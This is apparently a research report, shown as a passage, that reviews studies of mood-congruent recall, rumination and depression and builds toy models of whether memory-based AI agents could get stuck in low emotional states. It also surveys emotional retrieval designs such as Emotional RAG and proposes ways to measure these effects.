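Negative practice clearly improved recall of negative words. The effect of positive practice was harder to see at this stage, because the two practice groups didn't differ significantly on positive words.

A week later the students took a test on the full list at home. They had forgotten a great deal, but each practice group now had a clear advantage on the kind of word it had practised. Comparing those two groups is fairest because they had done equal amounts of retrieval. Judging by the printed statistics, the negative-practice group recalled about 17 percentage points more of the negative words than the positive-practice group. Even the single test at the end of the first session had a lasting effect. Students recalled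 33.7% of the words from that test and 22.2% of the others, although nobody had told them which answers were right.

The effect on mood was much weaker. On a nine-point scale of positive mood, the positive-practice group began at 7.1 and ended the session at 7.2. The negative-practice group fell from 6.9 to 6.0, but the group without practice also fell, from 6.9 to 6.4, and both groups averaged 6.2 straight after training. Ratings of negative mood showed no significant effects, and all the groups began the second session with almost identical positive moods. Positive retrieval seems to have prevented the usual drop in mood during a tedious task, but the results don't establish that negative retrieval made anyone feel worse.

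Vrijsen and colleagues also asked each student to describe a memorable event from their life, and practice had no direct effect on whether that event was happy or sad. Students who recalled more positive words tended to describe happier events, but the statistical model as a whole wasn't significant. The researchers nevertheless describe the bias as transferring to mood and personal memory, which is more than these results support.

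In this experiment, retrieval reinforced later retrieval, but the researchers chose what each student retrieved. In a full loop, mood would determine that. The students were also mostly free of depression, and the material was vocabulary, such as the Dutch word for guilt, which might affect mood less than a painful memory from someone's own life.

### Happy memories as a brake

Parrott and Sabini found that people in a sad mood recalled happier memories than people in a happy mood, the reverse of mood congruence. Greenberg and Meiran (2014), in *The role of emotional engagement and mood valence in retrieval fluency*, report that this pattern appeared in three laboratory experiments and in everyday settings. Students who had just received a bad grade recalled happier events than those who had received a good one, and people recalled happier events on cloudy days than on sunny ones.

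Josephson and colleagues found evidence that people deliberately recall happy memories to counteract a sad mood. They put participants in a sad or neutral mood and asked them to recall two memories, letting them choose happy or sad ones. Most of the sad group chose a happy memory the second time, and most of those who did said they were trying to counteract their mood. A loop with this response could fade after a single pass, because the sad memory prompts a search for a happier one.

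People find it harder to counter a mood by recalling memories of the opposite mood when they are absorbed in it. Greenberg and Meiran showed students a film about a soldier killed in action and the bereaved family, then asked for happy memories. They also showed a comedy and asked for sad memories. Before each film, they told some students to let themselves feel any emotions fully and others to watch in a detached way. The absorbed students took an average of 9.3 seconds to find their first memory of the opposite mood, compared with 4.4 seconds for the detached students, and found fewer such memories in total. In a further experiment, absorption didn't hinder recall of memories that matched the mood, so it seems to hinder recall of opposite-mood memories without slowing recall in general.

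### Why the repair fails in depression

*Autobiographical Memory Disturbances in Depression* (Köhler, Carvalho and colleagues, 2015) reviews evidence that depressed people reach positive memories more slowly. It also reports that people with a history of depression don't seem to feel better after recalling something positive, and that such recall can sometimes do harm. This may be partly because their happy memories tend to be less vivid and less intense than those of people who have never had depression.

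Watkins reports a result from Joormann and Siemer in which dysphoric and non-dysphoric participants ruminated for eight minutes after a procedure had put them in a negative mood. The dysphoric participants then recalled more negative memories, but the others recalled more positive ones. Self-focus can apparently sustain the cycle of negative recall and rumination in dysphoric people while helping others begin to repair their mood.

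Later work by Joormann and Ian Gotlib suggests why a happy memory may not be enough. Foland-Ross and Gotlib (2012), in *Cognitive and Neural Aspects of Information Processing in Major Depressive Disorder*, describe an experiment in which people learned two short lists of words and were then told to forget one. When a word from the list they were told to forget reappeared, depressed people took longer than others to decide that it no longer counted, but only if the word was negative. The people who had the most difficulty clearing the negative words also ruminated more, even after the researchers adjusted for symptoms of depression. If the same thing happens with life events, the memory of a good holiday may compete with last week's argument in a depressed person's mind instead of replacing it.

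Depression may also make recall depend more on whatever cue is at hand. In *The Impact of Affective Context on Autobiographical Recollection in Depression*, Hitchcock, Golden and colleagues (2017) asked 37 people with recurrent depression for unhappy memories but used cheerful cue words, such as "joy", for half of them. The more severe people's symptoms were, the less unhappy the memories they produced in response to the cheerful words, whereas a simple bias towards sad memories should have made the task easy. The researchers think these people had trouble overriding the tone of the cue. In daily life the cue is often the person's own gloomy thought, so the same difficulty would usually lead them to unhappy memories. The link with severity is only a correlation, although people in the general community with poorer working memory showed a similar pattern.

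This result fits with doubts about how large the problem is. Köhler and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of studies in which people recalled personal events in response to cue words. It didn't confirm that depressed people recall significantly more negative and fewer positive events. Their tendency to recall general themes instead of particular occasions was much more consistent.

### Asking why and noticing how

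That tendency may come partly from how people dwell on things. In abstract rumination, a person asks why something happened and what it means. In concrete dwelling, they focus on the details of the experience, such as what they saw and felt from moment to moment.

*The effects of analytical and experiential rumination on autobiographical memory specificity* (Crane, Barnhofer and colleagues, 2007) compared the two kinds of rumination in 33 people who had recovered from depression. Everyone spent eight minutes focusing on the same 28 topics, including their fatigue and their hopes. One group thought about the causes, meanings and consequences of each topic, while the other paid attention to what each felt like. Before and after, participants tried to recall a specific event for each of 18 cue words, and the researchers gave each answer up to four points for specificity.

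Scores fell significantly only among people who had tended to ruminate when depressed and who had now dwelt on the causes and meanings. Their scores dropped by an average of 5.5 points out of 72, equivalent to one or two specific memories turning into blanks. Only 16 people were in the high-rumination half, split between the two tasks, so the result needs replication. Because neither task changed mood, the study helps separate the effect of abstract thinking on memory from the effect of mood.

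In another experiment, Watkins made people fail at something and then had them write about the failure, focusing either on why they felt as they did or on how they felt from moment to moment. People prone to dwell on failures were in a worse mood 12 hours later if they had written about why, but not if they had written about how.

Concrete thinking can also help happy memories lift a low mood. Greenberg and Meiran report that Werner-Seidler and Moulds asked depressed people to recall happy events. The participants' mood improved significantly when they concentrated on the details, but they had difficulty benefiting when they analysed the memory in an abstract, ruminative way. A happy memory can reinforce a person's negative view of themselves if it leads them to ask why life is no longer like that.

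Abstraction may also reinforce itself. *Repeated Retrieval of Generalized Memories can Impair Specific Autobiographical Recall* (2021) attributes this impairment to retrieval-induced forgetting, in which practising one memory makes related ones harder to recall. Someone who keeps recalling that "I always let people down" may find it harder to remember a particular evening when they didn't. Agents that keep general lessons but discard the logs behind them could lose the counterexamples more permanently.

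### Retraining the bias

If practice can create a negative memory bias, practising the recall of positive material might treat one. *Effectiveness of memory bias modification in reducing depression and rumination symptoms* (Atashipour, Momeni and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 40 university students in Iran who had mild depression. The students learned French words with Persian translations over five rounds of study and testing. Half practised retrieving positive words and half neutral ones.

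A week after the training, students in the positive group recalled about three more positive words and about three fewer negative words than those in the neutral group. But their average depression score fell only from 13.2 to 12.4, while the neutral group's stayed at 13.1, and the difference wasn't significant. Rumination scores fell by about a point in both groups. When the students described a recent event, 12 in the positive group and 10 in the neutral group chose a happy one. For an important event from any time in their lives, the numbers were 10 and 11.

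This is weak evidence that retraining can't work. The students had one training session and a follow-up test, and their scores at the start left little room for improvement. The words also had no particular connection to their lives. Eight of the original 48 students dropped out, and no group went without training. The researchers calculated that groups of 20 would give them an 88% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. The chance is closer to a third for a simple comparison of two groups, though adjusting for earlier scores would raise it somewhat.

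Other trials summarised by Atashipour and colleagues had similar results. In two studies of ruminating and dysphoric people, Vrijsen and others again produced a bias towards the practised words, but positive training reduced symptoms no more than neutral training did. A later study gave 96 dysphoric people six days of memory training on a smartphone. Positive memory bias increased, but it also did so in a sham-training group, and depressive symptoms didn't improve.

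Programmes that use people's own memories look more promising. A meta-analysis of 15 studies found that they reduced depression by 0.32 standard deviations, a fairly small effect. In a separate trial, people with depression practised removing negative material from working memory for six days, and their depression and rumination improved. This training targets the difficulty Joormann and Gotlib had found and doesn't try to make happy memories more available.

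### Which links have causal evidence

A link has causal evidence if researchers changed one side of it, preferably at random, and the other side moved.

| Link in people | What researchers changed | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mood to recall | Mood | Causal, though some people recall the opposite of their mood |
| Rumination to mood | How people thought | Causal for people who already felt low |
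| Recall to later recall | Which words people practised | Causal over a week, for vocabulary |
| Recall to mood | Which words people practised | Some causal evidence that positive recall protects mood; unclear for negative recall |
| Rumination to later depression | Nothing | Correlational |

The link from recall to mood is the weakest of those researchers have tested experimentally, and a memory loop needs it. Bower and Mayer's hypnosis sessions showed that people can become sad when an experimenter tells them to relive a sad event, but a loop depends on whatever memories a low mood happens to bring back.

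None of these experiments tested the whole loop. To do that, researchers would have to lower people's mood, let the mood determine what they recalled, and then replace those memories for half the participants to see whether their mood recovered faster. The last step is impossible with people, because nobody can replace a memory that has just come to mind, but researchers can replace the records that an agent retrieves.

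## When the loop settles, swings or locks in

Even if every link in the loop is real, an agent could still recover from a bad day within a few sessions. The outcome depends on the links' combined strength, as a small model helps show.

### A toy model

This illustrative model uses invented numbers. An agent's state $s$ runs from −1 (very low) to 1 (very high). Its memory store holds $n_+$ positive memories, each with valence $v = 1$, and $n_-$ negative memories, each with $v = -1$. The agent recalls each memory with weight $e^{\beta s v}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of mood-congruent recall. If $\beta$ is 0.8 and the state is −0.5, a negative memory has a weight of 1.49 and a positive one 0.67, so the agent is about 2.2 times as likely to recall any given negative memory as any given positive one.

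The average valence of what the agent recalls is

$$\bar v = \frac{n_+ e^{\beta s} - n_- e^{-\beta s}}{n_+ e^{\beta s} + n_- e^{-\beta s}} = \tanh\left(\beta s + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{n_+}{n_-}\right)$$

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that stays between −1 and 1 and nearly equals its input when the input is small. After each recall, the state moves a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards this average:

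$$s_{t+1} = s_t + \alpha\,(\bar v - s_t)$$

With equal numbers of positive and negative memories, the logarithm is zero, so a small $s$ produces an average recalled valence of about $\beta s$. One pass therefore multiplies a small change in state by $1 - \alpha + \alpha\beta$. This factor, the loop gain, is above one whenever $\beta$ is above one. $\alpha$ affects only how fast the state changes.

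Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5 and a bad day has left the agent's state at −0.4. If $\beta$ is 0.8, the state recovers to −0.13 after ten passes and keeps moving towards 0. If $\beta$ is 1.5, the state falls to −0.83 after ten passes and settles near −0.86. The fall stops because about 93% of what the agent recalls is negative by then, so that share can't rise much further.

| Memory store | β | Where the state settles |
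|---|---|---|
| 50 positive, 50 negative | 0.8 | 0 |
| 50 positive, 50 negative | 1.5 | −0.86 or 0.86, depending on the start |
| 40 positive, 60 negative | 0 | −0.20 |
| 40 positive, 60 negative | 0.8 | −0.59 |

The last two rows show that a stable loop can still greatly amplify an imbalance in the store. With no recall bias, the agent's state matches the store, but with $\beta$ at 0.8, the same store holds the state almost three times as low. For small imbalances the multiplier is $1/(1-\beta)$, which is five when $\beta$ is 0.8. An agent that seems much gloomier than its records might therefore have a loop gain well below one.

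An agent that has locked in is also hard to move by adding good memories. If $\beta$ is 1.5 and the agent is stuck in the low state, it stays there until just over 60% of its memories are positive, then jumps to a state of about 0.92. Someone adding good memories one at a time would see only modest improvement before the jump, and might reasonably give up just before reaching it.

The toy model favours the loop by assuming that recalled memories pull the state all the way to their own valence. In people, this link from recall to mood has the weakest evidence. If the state instead moves towards $\kappa \bar v$, where $\kappa$ is between 0 and 1, the loop grows only if $\kappa\beta$ is above one. Halving $\kappa$, the influence of memories on the state, therefore doubles the recall bias needed for the loop to lock in. People who answer a sad mood with happy memories have a negative $\beta$,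 and their mood returns to neutral faster than it would with no bias.

### When the agent also writes the memories

The store has been fixed so far, but now the agent writes a new memory after every task. A share $\lambda$ of that memory's tone comes from the agent's state and the rest from what happened. Good and bad events are equally common. The store is large, so the state settles before the balance of memories changes much.

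If the store's average valence is slightly off zero, at $m$, the state settles near $m/(1-\beta)$. New memories then have an average valence of $\lambda m/(1-\beta)$. The store becomes more lopsided if this is further from zero than $m$ is, which happens when

$$\lambda + \beta > 1$$

With $\beta$ at 0.8 and $\lambda$ at 0.1, a slightly negative store gradually returns to balance. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the store grows more negative until about 69% of the memories are negative and the state is near −0.77, even though half of the agent's tasks went well. A $\beta$ of 0.8 was harmless while the store was fixed, and a $\lambda$ of 0.5 is harmless if recall is unbiased, so testing each link separately could miss a loop that locks in.

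In the boundary case where $\beta$ is 0 but every new memory copies the agent's state, the store tends neither to recover nor to get worse. This is Pólya's urn, a process whose final mixture depends heavily on luck in the first few draws. Two early failure notes could permanently skew an agent's memory, even without state-dependent retrieval.

Most real systems also differ from the toy version in that they return a few top-ranked records instead of a weighted average of all of them. If a system returns five records and ten have nearly equal scores, a tiny bonus for matching the mood could replace all five. If the scores are far apart, the same bonus would change nothing. So an agent may not have a single $\beta$, and a value measured on a store full of near-ties could badly overstate the bias where scores are further apart.

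### Moods that follow surprises

The toy agent can stay low because its state follows the level of what it recalls. Moods also respond to surprise, which can produce swings instead. The clearest model comes from *Interaction between emotional state and learning underlies mood instability* (Eldar and Niv, 2015), which begins with an experiment on how mood affects the value people place on rewards.

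Fifty-six people played games in which they chose between slot machines that paid 25 cents with a probability of 20%, 40% or 60%. After the first game, the researchers spun a wheel of fortune that they had secretly rigged so that half the players won $7 and half lost $7. The players then played two more games with new machines. In a final test, they chose between machines that paid out equally often, some from before the spin and some from after it.

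People with high scores on a questionnaire about unstable, elated moods favoured the later machines if they had won the draw and the earlier ones if they had lost. People with low scores showed no such bias. The result appeared in two groups, though only at the edge of statistical significance in each ($p = 0.05$). In the group scanned while playing, the response to rewards in the striatum, a brain region involved in learning from reward, shifted in the same direction. Participants' estimates of how often each machine paid did not change, so the wins probably felt bigger without seeming more frequent.

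By the third game, winners and losers of the draw no longer differed significantly in reported mood, but the test after that game still showed the bias. Mood had apparently altered what people learned, which then affected their choices after the mood had faded. An agent that grades its work too harshly on a bad day and stores the grade could show the same pattern.

Eldar and Niv put the effect into a model of learning by trial and error:

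$$\delta = r f^{\,m} - v, \qquad v \leftarrow v + \eta_v\,\delta$$

$$h \leftarrow h + \eta_h(\delta - h), \qquad m = \tanh h$$

Here $r$ is the real reward, $v$ is the reward the person expects (no longer a memory's valence), and $\delta$ is the surprise. The quantity $h$ is a running average of recent surprises, and mood $m$ is that average squeezed between −1 and 1. The learning rates $\eta_v$ and $\eta_h$ determine how fast expectations and mood change. Mood affects the perceived reward through $f$. When $f = 1$, mood has no effect. A good mood makes rewards seem larger when $f$ is above 1 and smaller when it is below 1.

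If the reward is always 10 and $f$ is 1.2, a person in the best possible mood perceives a reward of 12 and gradually learns to expect 12. As the expectation rises, the person has fewer pleasant surprises and the mood fades. The reward then looks like 10 again, 2 less than expected, so the person is disappointed. In a bad mood the reward can look as small as 8.3, and the person learns to expect too little. Later rewards are then a pleasant surprise, and the cycle starts again.

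This is why the model swings and doesn't run away. A good mood needs a continuing supply of pleasant surprises, but it also raises the expectations that use them up. Mood and expectation keep moving within limits if

$$f > \exp\left(\frac{1}{r}\left(1 + \frac{\eta_v}{\eta_h}\right)\right)$$

For a reward of 10 and equal learning rates, the threshold for permanent swings is an $f$ of $e^{0.2}$, or about 1.22. The published simulation uses an $f$ of 1.2 to show oscillation. This is just below the threshold, so by the formula the swings would die out, but only after several hundred trials.

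Expectations that adjust quickly make the system more stable. If they changed ten times as fast as mood, the threshold would rise to 3.0. Bigger rewards make it less stable, but a reward's numerical value depends on the units, and a reward of 1 would put the threshold at 7.4. The 1.22 threshold is therefore not a general danger line for people, let alone for software.

The experiment supports the model's assumptions better than its main prediction. Participants with higher questionnaire scores tended to have a higher estimated $f$ ($r = 0.30$), but nobody in the study went through a cycle of moods. Eldar and Niv acknowledge that a proper test would need several mood-changing outcomes in a row, and that human mood cycles usually take months. They also found that a perfectly predictable reward doesn't start the swings, because something unexpected has to happen first.

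### When a memory brings back its context

Unlike Eldar and Niv's model, retrieved-context models describe the recall of particular events, and they give the most detailed account of how recalling one sad event could lead to another. The best known is the Context Maintenance and Retrieval model (CMR), which psychologists developed to explain the order in which people recall lists of words.

In CMR, a person's mental context is a list of numbers that changes a little with each experience. *Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Attention Mechanistically Map to the Architecture of Human Memory* (2025) describes the update, which has this form:

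$$c_i = \rho\,c_{i-1} + \gamma\,x_i$$

The new context $c_i$ mixes the old one with $x_i$, the context the latest item brings. The drift rate $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the new item counts, and $\rho$ keeps the length of the context at 1. The model links each item to the context in which it appeared. During retrieval, it compares the present context with those stored links, and the items that match best are the most likely to be recalled.

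A recalled item then brings back its own context, which enters the same equation as the next $x$, so recall becomes a loop. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.5 and the context starts out neutral. If three purely sad memories come back in a row, the sad part of the context rises to 0.50, then 0.83, then 0.95. One neutral memory lowers it only to 0.69, so another sad memory is still a good match. But context also includes the time and the task at hand, and a strong cue from either can redirect recall.

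Talmi, Lohnas and Daw (2019), in *A Retrieved Context Model of the Emotional Modulation of Memory*, added emotion to CMR as another part of the context. The best-fitting of the several versions they tried also let emotional arousal increase the attention an item receives during learning. The model's treatment of context predicts that people will recall emotional items in clusters, as Long and colleagues found in an experiment. People who had studied mixed lists tended to recall positive words after other positive words and negative words after other negative ones. The pattern held after the researchers accounted for similarities in the words' meanings.

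Clustering suggests that the emotion of one recalled item helps to select the next. A study that only counted how many items people recalled would miss this part of the loop. But *The power of negative and positive episodic memories*, a review of emotional memory, notes that researchers haven't yet linked the amount of clustering to how much better people remember emotional material. The order of recall and the number of items recalled may have partly separate causes.

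Talmi and colleagues also cite evidence that people remember more when their moods at learning and recall match. They call this mood congruency, but in this report's terms it is mood dependence. Bower and Mayer failed to replicate the effect, which is a reason not to rely on it too heavily. The model depends less on this effect for sad events than for neutral ones, because a sad event usually creates a sad context itself.

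In this model, people can also recover an event's emotional context more easily than its temporal context after a delay, so old memories would depend more on emotion as a cue. A software agent whose records have exact timestamps needn't have this problem if its retrieval rule uses them for more than favouring recent records.

### Low mood after stress

Cohen and Kahana (2022), in *A memory-based theory of emotional disorders*, applied the same approach to depression and post-traumatic stress disorder. In their model, a cue from the surroundings brings back a memory, which then brings back the emotional context of the original event. They show that this can produce persistent low mood after chronic stress and intrusive memories of painful events. The low mood may persist because long-lasting stress attaches it to many ordinary things. After a year of trouble at work, the office, the commute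 and the sound of a new email might bring the mood back.

The theory also covers rumination. According to *Specialized recall procedures*, a review of methods for studying memory, Cohen and Kahana modelled it as silent free recall, in which people go over past experiences without an outside prompt. Each silent recall can create new learning, which is a human version of write-back. For example, someone who thinks about an argument on a pleasant walk may link the argument to the walk.

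Rivka Cohen (2023) tested part of the theory in a dissertation also titled *A Memory-Based Theory of Emotional Disorders*. Cohen asked people in two samples to report their emotional reactions to events over a week. The samples included people with major depression, people with generalised anxiety disorder and people with neither. Cohen then used CMR's equations to estimate how long the emotional context of earlier events lasted.

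Earlier events did affect reactions to later ones. After a run of bad events, a good one produced less positive emotion and a new bad one hurt more. The reverse was true after a run of good events. People with more severe depression or anxiety also updated their negative context faster, which corresponds to a higher $\gamma$ for bad events, but not their positive context. Repetitive negative thinking statistically accounted for the link between severity and faster updating, and Cohen suggests that such thinking may keep refreshing the negative context.

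These diaries recorded events and emotions as they happened in people's lives, which makes them more realistic than word lists but weaker evidence about memory. If a bad morning makes a bad afternoon feel worse, the person may be recalling the morning or may simply still be upset. A model with lingering mood and no retrieval would predict much the same diary entries. The study would be a better test of the loop if participants had also reported which past events came to mind, ideally before they rated how they felt.

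### Repetition without mood

A memory system can get stuck on the same few items even if mood plays no part. ACT-R, a widely used computer model of human thinking, ranks memories by how recently and how often a person has used them. Morita, Pitakchokchai and colleagues (2021), in *Regulating Ruminative Web-browsing Based on the Counterbalance Modeling Approach*, give its standard equations:

$$A_i = B_i + S_i + \epsilon_i, \qquad B_i = \ln\left(\sum_{j=1}^{n} t_j^{-d}\right) + \beta_i$$

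The activation $A_i$ of a memory combines its history of use ($B_i$), its associations with the present situation ($S_i$) and random noise ($\epsilon_i$). Each past use $j$ adds a term that shrinks with the time $t_j$ since that use, at a rate set by $d$. The constant $\beta_i$ adjusts for the individual memory and is unrelated to the toy model's $\beta$.

With $d$ = 0.5 and the constant ignored, the memory of a failure 100 minutes ago has a history score of −2.3, and the memory of a success 25 minutes ago has a higher score of −1.6. If a chance association causes the failure to be recalled, its score a minute later is 0.1, well above that of the success. This makes the failure likely to be recalled again, which raises its score again.

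This resembles the recency loop in *Generative Agents*, but there a new retrieval only resets the time since the memory was last retrieved. In ACT-R every retrieval adds to the total, so repeated recall has a longer-lasting effect. The logarithm slows the growth, and random noise occasionally causes a different memory to be retrieved. With too little noise, the model keeps retrieving the same few memories, which other ACT-R researchers have called "out-of-control looping".

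Marieke van Vugt and colleagues built on this in two models that Morita and colleagues summarise. In the first, the simulated person drifts from a task into a chain of memories until something prompts them to return to it. The second adds moods such as "cheerful", "down" and "insecure", and when a negative mood is active, the simulated person cycles through a few high-priority memories. The basic equations can produce repetition without mood, so mood mainly affects which memories the simulated person gets stuck on.

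Morita and colleagues tried to use the noise term to help people. Their browser extension showed 12 students pictures of products they had looked at before, chosen by an ACT-R model connected to a heart-rate sensor. For half of the students, signs of stress made the model's choices more varied instead of more repetitive. They report that this version suppressed negative, ruminative browsing. With only six students in each group, this is weak evidence.

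### Inertia, instability and reactivity

*A Formal Theory of Mood Instability* (Zavlis, Bentall and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways to describe mood over time. A person can score high on one and low on another. Inertia is a mood's tendency to persist, which researchers usually estimate from how well one mood rating predicts the next. Instability is the size of the changes between successive ratings. Reactivity is how strongly a person's emotions respond to events.

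A person whose mood ratings go low, low, low, high, high, high has the same overall spread as one whose ratings alternate between low and high, but much more inertia and much less instability. Studies of depression have found strong inertia in negative emotions, while people with borderline personality disorder show more instability than people with depression. An agent that locks in would look like the first person, and one with Eldar and Niv's swings could look like either, depending on how often someone measured it.

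Zavlis and colleagues propose that all three patterns can come from the way people evaluate events. Their starting point is the equation

$$V(R) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\pi(R - \mu)}}$$

in which $R$ is the raw value of what happened, $\mu$ is the value the person hoped for or expected, and $\pi$ is the weight on the difference. $V$ is the resulting feeling, from 0 to 1, and an event that exactly meets expectations gives 0.5. If an event falls one unit short, a weight of 1 gives 0.27 and a weight of 3 gives 0.05. People who are very certain of their evaluations have a high weight and so react more strongly. By extending this equation over time, the researchers simulated inertia, instability and reactivity within a single framework.

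The theory doesn't require anyone to retrieve an old memory, so inertia in an agent's logs can have other causes. A badly worded system prompt could keep an agent's tone despondent for twenty sessions just as easily as a memory loop could.

### What to measure in an agent

Researchers could estimate each of the three quantities the toy model needs with a fairly simple experiment. To find $\beta$, they could give copies of an agent the same task, clock and memory store but put them in different states, for example by changing the tone of the recent text. The agents should write their own search queries, since a fixed query would hide one of the main ways state can affect retrieval. If agents in a state of 0.5 retrieve 60% positive records and agents in a state of −0.5 retrieve 40%, $\beta$ is about 0.41.

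To find $\kappa$, the researchers would choose the retrieved records themselves and measure the agent's state afterwards. If going from entirely negative to entirely positive records moves the state from −0.3 to 0.3, $\kappa$ is 0.3. The product $\kappa\beta$ is then about 0.12, far below 1, the value at which a balanced agent would lock in. To find $\lambda$, the researchers could show agents in different states the same record of events and compare the tone of the agents' notes.

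With write-back included, the condition for locking in becomes

$$\kappa(\beta + \lambda) > 1$$

In this example, even an agent that copied its state directly into every note would reach only 0.42. The numbers are invented, but they show how a loop could fade despite a real bias in recall. An agent's state has no natural unit of measurement, but the choice of unit doesn't affect the formula's result. If researchers doubled all their state scores, $\kappa$ would double, $\beta$ and $\lambda$ would halve, and the result would stay the same.

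Testing the other models requires different measurements. For Eldar and Niv's model, researchers would record what an agent expects before each task, then check whether its state follows the outcome or the gap between outcome and expectation. They would also check whether the agent grades the same work higher when it is in a good state. For CMR, they would have the agent retrieve a neutral record that it wrote while in a low state. If this lowers its state again, the record has brought back the earlier state as well as its content. For ACT-R, they would measure how much retrieving a record raises the chance of retrieving it again, and how random the choice of record is.

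Recording the order of retrieval is also useful. Van Vugt, Hitchcock and colleagues (2012) argue in *The Effects of Mindfulness-Based Cognitive Therapy on Affective Memory Recall Dynamics* that questionnaires about rumination can't separate a negative memory bias from the "stickiness" of negative states. In an agent that searches its store several times during a task, stickiness could be measured as the increase in the chance of retrieving a negative record when the previous one was negative.

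A single session may give a misleading estimate of any of these. In Vrijsen and colleagues' vocabulary experiment, some students had no retrieval practice. On the first day, those in this group who ruminated more recalled more of the negative words. A week later that link had disappeared, and those who brooded more recalled more of the positive words.

The effects of write-back take even longer to show. The toy agent with $\beta$ at 0.8 and $\lambda$ at 0.5 eventually locks in, but if it started with 1,000 memories, 51% of them negative, it would have to write roughly another 1,000 before the negative share reached 53%. A trial of ten sessions would almost certainly not reveal a problem.

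## Agents designed to recall by mood

Some developers have deliberately built emotion into their agents' memory. Most of these agents' retrieval rules don't use the agent's own mood, even though these agents seem the most likely to have a feedback loop between mood and recall. The rules instead match memories to the emotion in a user's question, or favour any memory with strong emotion attached. The agents that do have a lasting mood use it mainly to shape what they write or do next.

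### Why designers want emotional memory

*Sentipolis* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "emotional amnesia" for a fault in simulated characters. For example, Bob and Alice argue, but when they next meet, they talk as if nothing had happened. Repeated friendly conversations may also fail to strengthen a friendship. Such characters would be of little use for studying how alliances form.

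A search by similarity can also miss important events because, as *PsychoAgent* points out, an old event may share few words with the present conversation and still affect whether one person trusts another. *ENPMR-Bench* (2026) provides some evidence that the choice of memory affects the quality of emotional-support agents' responses. Responses based on inappropriate memories were fluent but scored lower for empathy and coherence.

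These are good reasons to store emotions, but not all of them are reasons to match memories to a mood. The most helpful memory for a sad user might be a happy one. *MemEmo* (2026), another benchmark, tests whether memory systems can extract, update and answer questions about the emotions in users' conversations. An agent could do these tasks well without having a mood of its own.

### Matching the emotion of the question

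Huang, Lan and colleagues (2024), in *Emotional RAG*, built an early emotional retrieval rule for agents that play fictional or historical characters. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model receives retrieved text before it answers.) GPT-3.5 rates each question from 1 to 10 on joy, acceptance, fear, surprise, sadness, disgust, anger and anticipation, and rates every stored exchange in the same way. The system then computes two distances between the question $q$ and each memory $k$:

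$$d_k^{\text{sem}} = \lVert \mathbf{x}_q - \mathbf{x}_k \rVert, \qquad d_k^{\text{emo}} = 1 - \cos(\mathbf{e}_q, \mathbf{e}_k)$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the embedding of a text and $\mathbf{e}$ is its list of eight emotion ratings. The model receives the ten memories with the smallest combined distance. Huang and colleagues combined the distances by adding them, multiplying them, or using one to make a shortlist and the other to reorder it.

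The choice can matter a great deal. Suppose someone asks the database agent an anxious question about its next migration. If text is rated only for joy, fear and sadness, the question might score (1, 8, 3), the failed migration (1, 9, 2) and the smooth one (9, 1, 1). A note about an office fire alarm has the same ratings as the failed migration. The semantic distances are invented.

| Memory | Semantic distance | Emotional distance | Added | Multiplied |
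|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer migration failed | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.007 |
| Supplier migration went smoothly | 0.50 | 0.74 | 1.24 | 0.37 |
| Fire alarm in the office | 1.30 | 0.01 | 1.31 | 0.013 |

Both rules rank the failure above the success, although the success is closer in meaning. Multiplication also ranks the irrelevant fire alarm above the success, because an emotional distance near zero makes almost any product small.

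In this formula, $\mathbf{e}_q$ is the emotion of the question. If a cheerful user writes after an anxious one, $\mathbf{e}_q$ changes and nothing carries over, so the agent has no mood that could persist or deepen. GPT-3.5 rates the emotion in each memory's text, not the mood the character was in when the memory formed. The rule is therefore closer to mood congruence, with the question's tone standing in for a mood, than to Bower's theory of mood-dependent memory, which Huang and colleagues say it applies. They also say that their results reinforce the theory, but the success of a rule that engineers wrote can't show how human memory works.

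The results were mixed. The agents played 32 characters and answered open-ended personality questionnaires. GPT-3.5 inferred each character's traits from the answers, and the researchers compared these traits with the ones people had voted for on a website. Full accuracy required all five of the "Big Five" traits to match.

| Model | Ordinary retrieval | Emotional retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-72B | 0.094 (3 characters) | 0.250 (8 characters) |
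| ChatGLM-6B | 0.125 (4 characters) | 0.094 (3 characters) |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.188 (6 characters) | 0.188 (6 characters) |

Huang and colleagues also used the Myers-Briggs test, which sorts people into 16 types, on these characters and two other sets. Across both tests, full accuracy rose in eight of twelve comparisons, fell in two and stayed the same in two. Most of the changes involved only one or two characters, and one set had just nine. This is modest evidence that emotional retrieval helps an agent stay in character. The tests can't show drift, because the agents' memories were fixed.

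Later designs refined the method. The survey *Artificial Emotion* (2025) describes a system that splits each question into parts and decides whether to search for each part by meaning, emotion or both. Its full accuracy on a Myers-Briggs test rose from 0.375 to 0.500. *Learn to Memorize* (2025) keeps the eight emotions but rates them with a small trained network, because ratings from a prompted language model are expensive and partly random. That randomness would also be a problem in a test for mood-biased recall, since the same memory could be rated gloomier one day than the next.

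### The right emotion from the wrong event

Emotion is a poor way to find a particular memory. For *Can Agents Relive Past Experiences?*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a store of 8,030 short texts, each labelled with one of 11 emotions, and asked 1,103 questions about specific texts. If someone asks how they felt when they won their first award, a system might find a memory of passing a test instead and still correctly answer "joy".

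| Retrieval by | Right event | Right emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 71.6% | 81.3% |
| Emotion | 4.4% | 28.7% |
| Sum of both | 72.2% | 82.4% |

Searching by both facts and emotion found the right event for only six more questions than searching by facts alone, which is well within the margin of error. When the system searched by emotion alone, 24.2% of its answers had the right emotion but came from the wrong event. An evaluation that checked only the emotion would have counted these as correct.

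The test favours facts because a language model wrote each question from the text of the memory it was about. Human experiments also suggest that mood matters least when the cue is this specific. Emotion could affect the result more with a vaguer question, such as how work has been going. An agent that relied heavily on emotion could then retrieve memories that fit its mood but have little to do with its task.

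Xie and colleagues also tested a system that found a memory by its facts and then judged its emotion again. It replaced 207 of 897 correct emotion labels with wrong ones and corrected only 13 of the 206 that were initially wrong. An agent that reinterprets old memories each time it reads them could therefore change their emotional tone even if it retrieves them accurately.

### Favouring intense memories

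Other systems favour strong emotion of any kind. *Not Forgotten* (2026) describes a robot head called Kim that stores the user's valence $v$ and arousal $a$ with each memory, both from −1 to 1, and computes the emotion's intensity:

$$I = \sqrt{v^2 + a^2}$$

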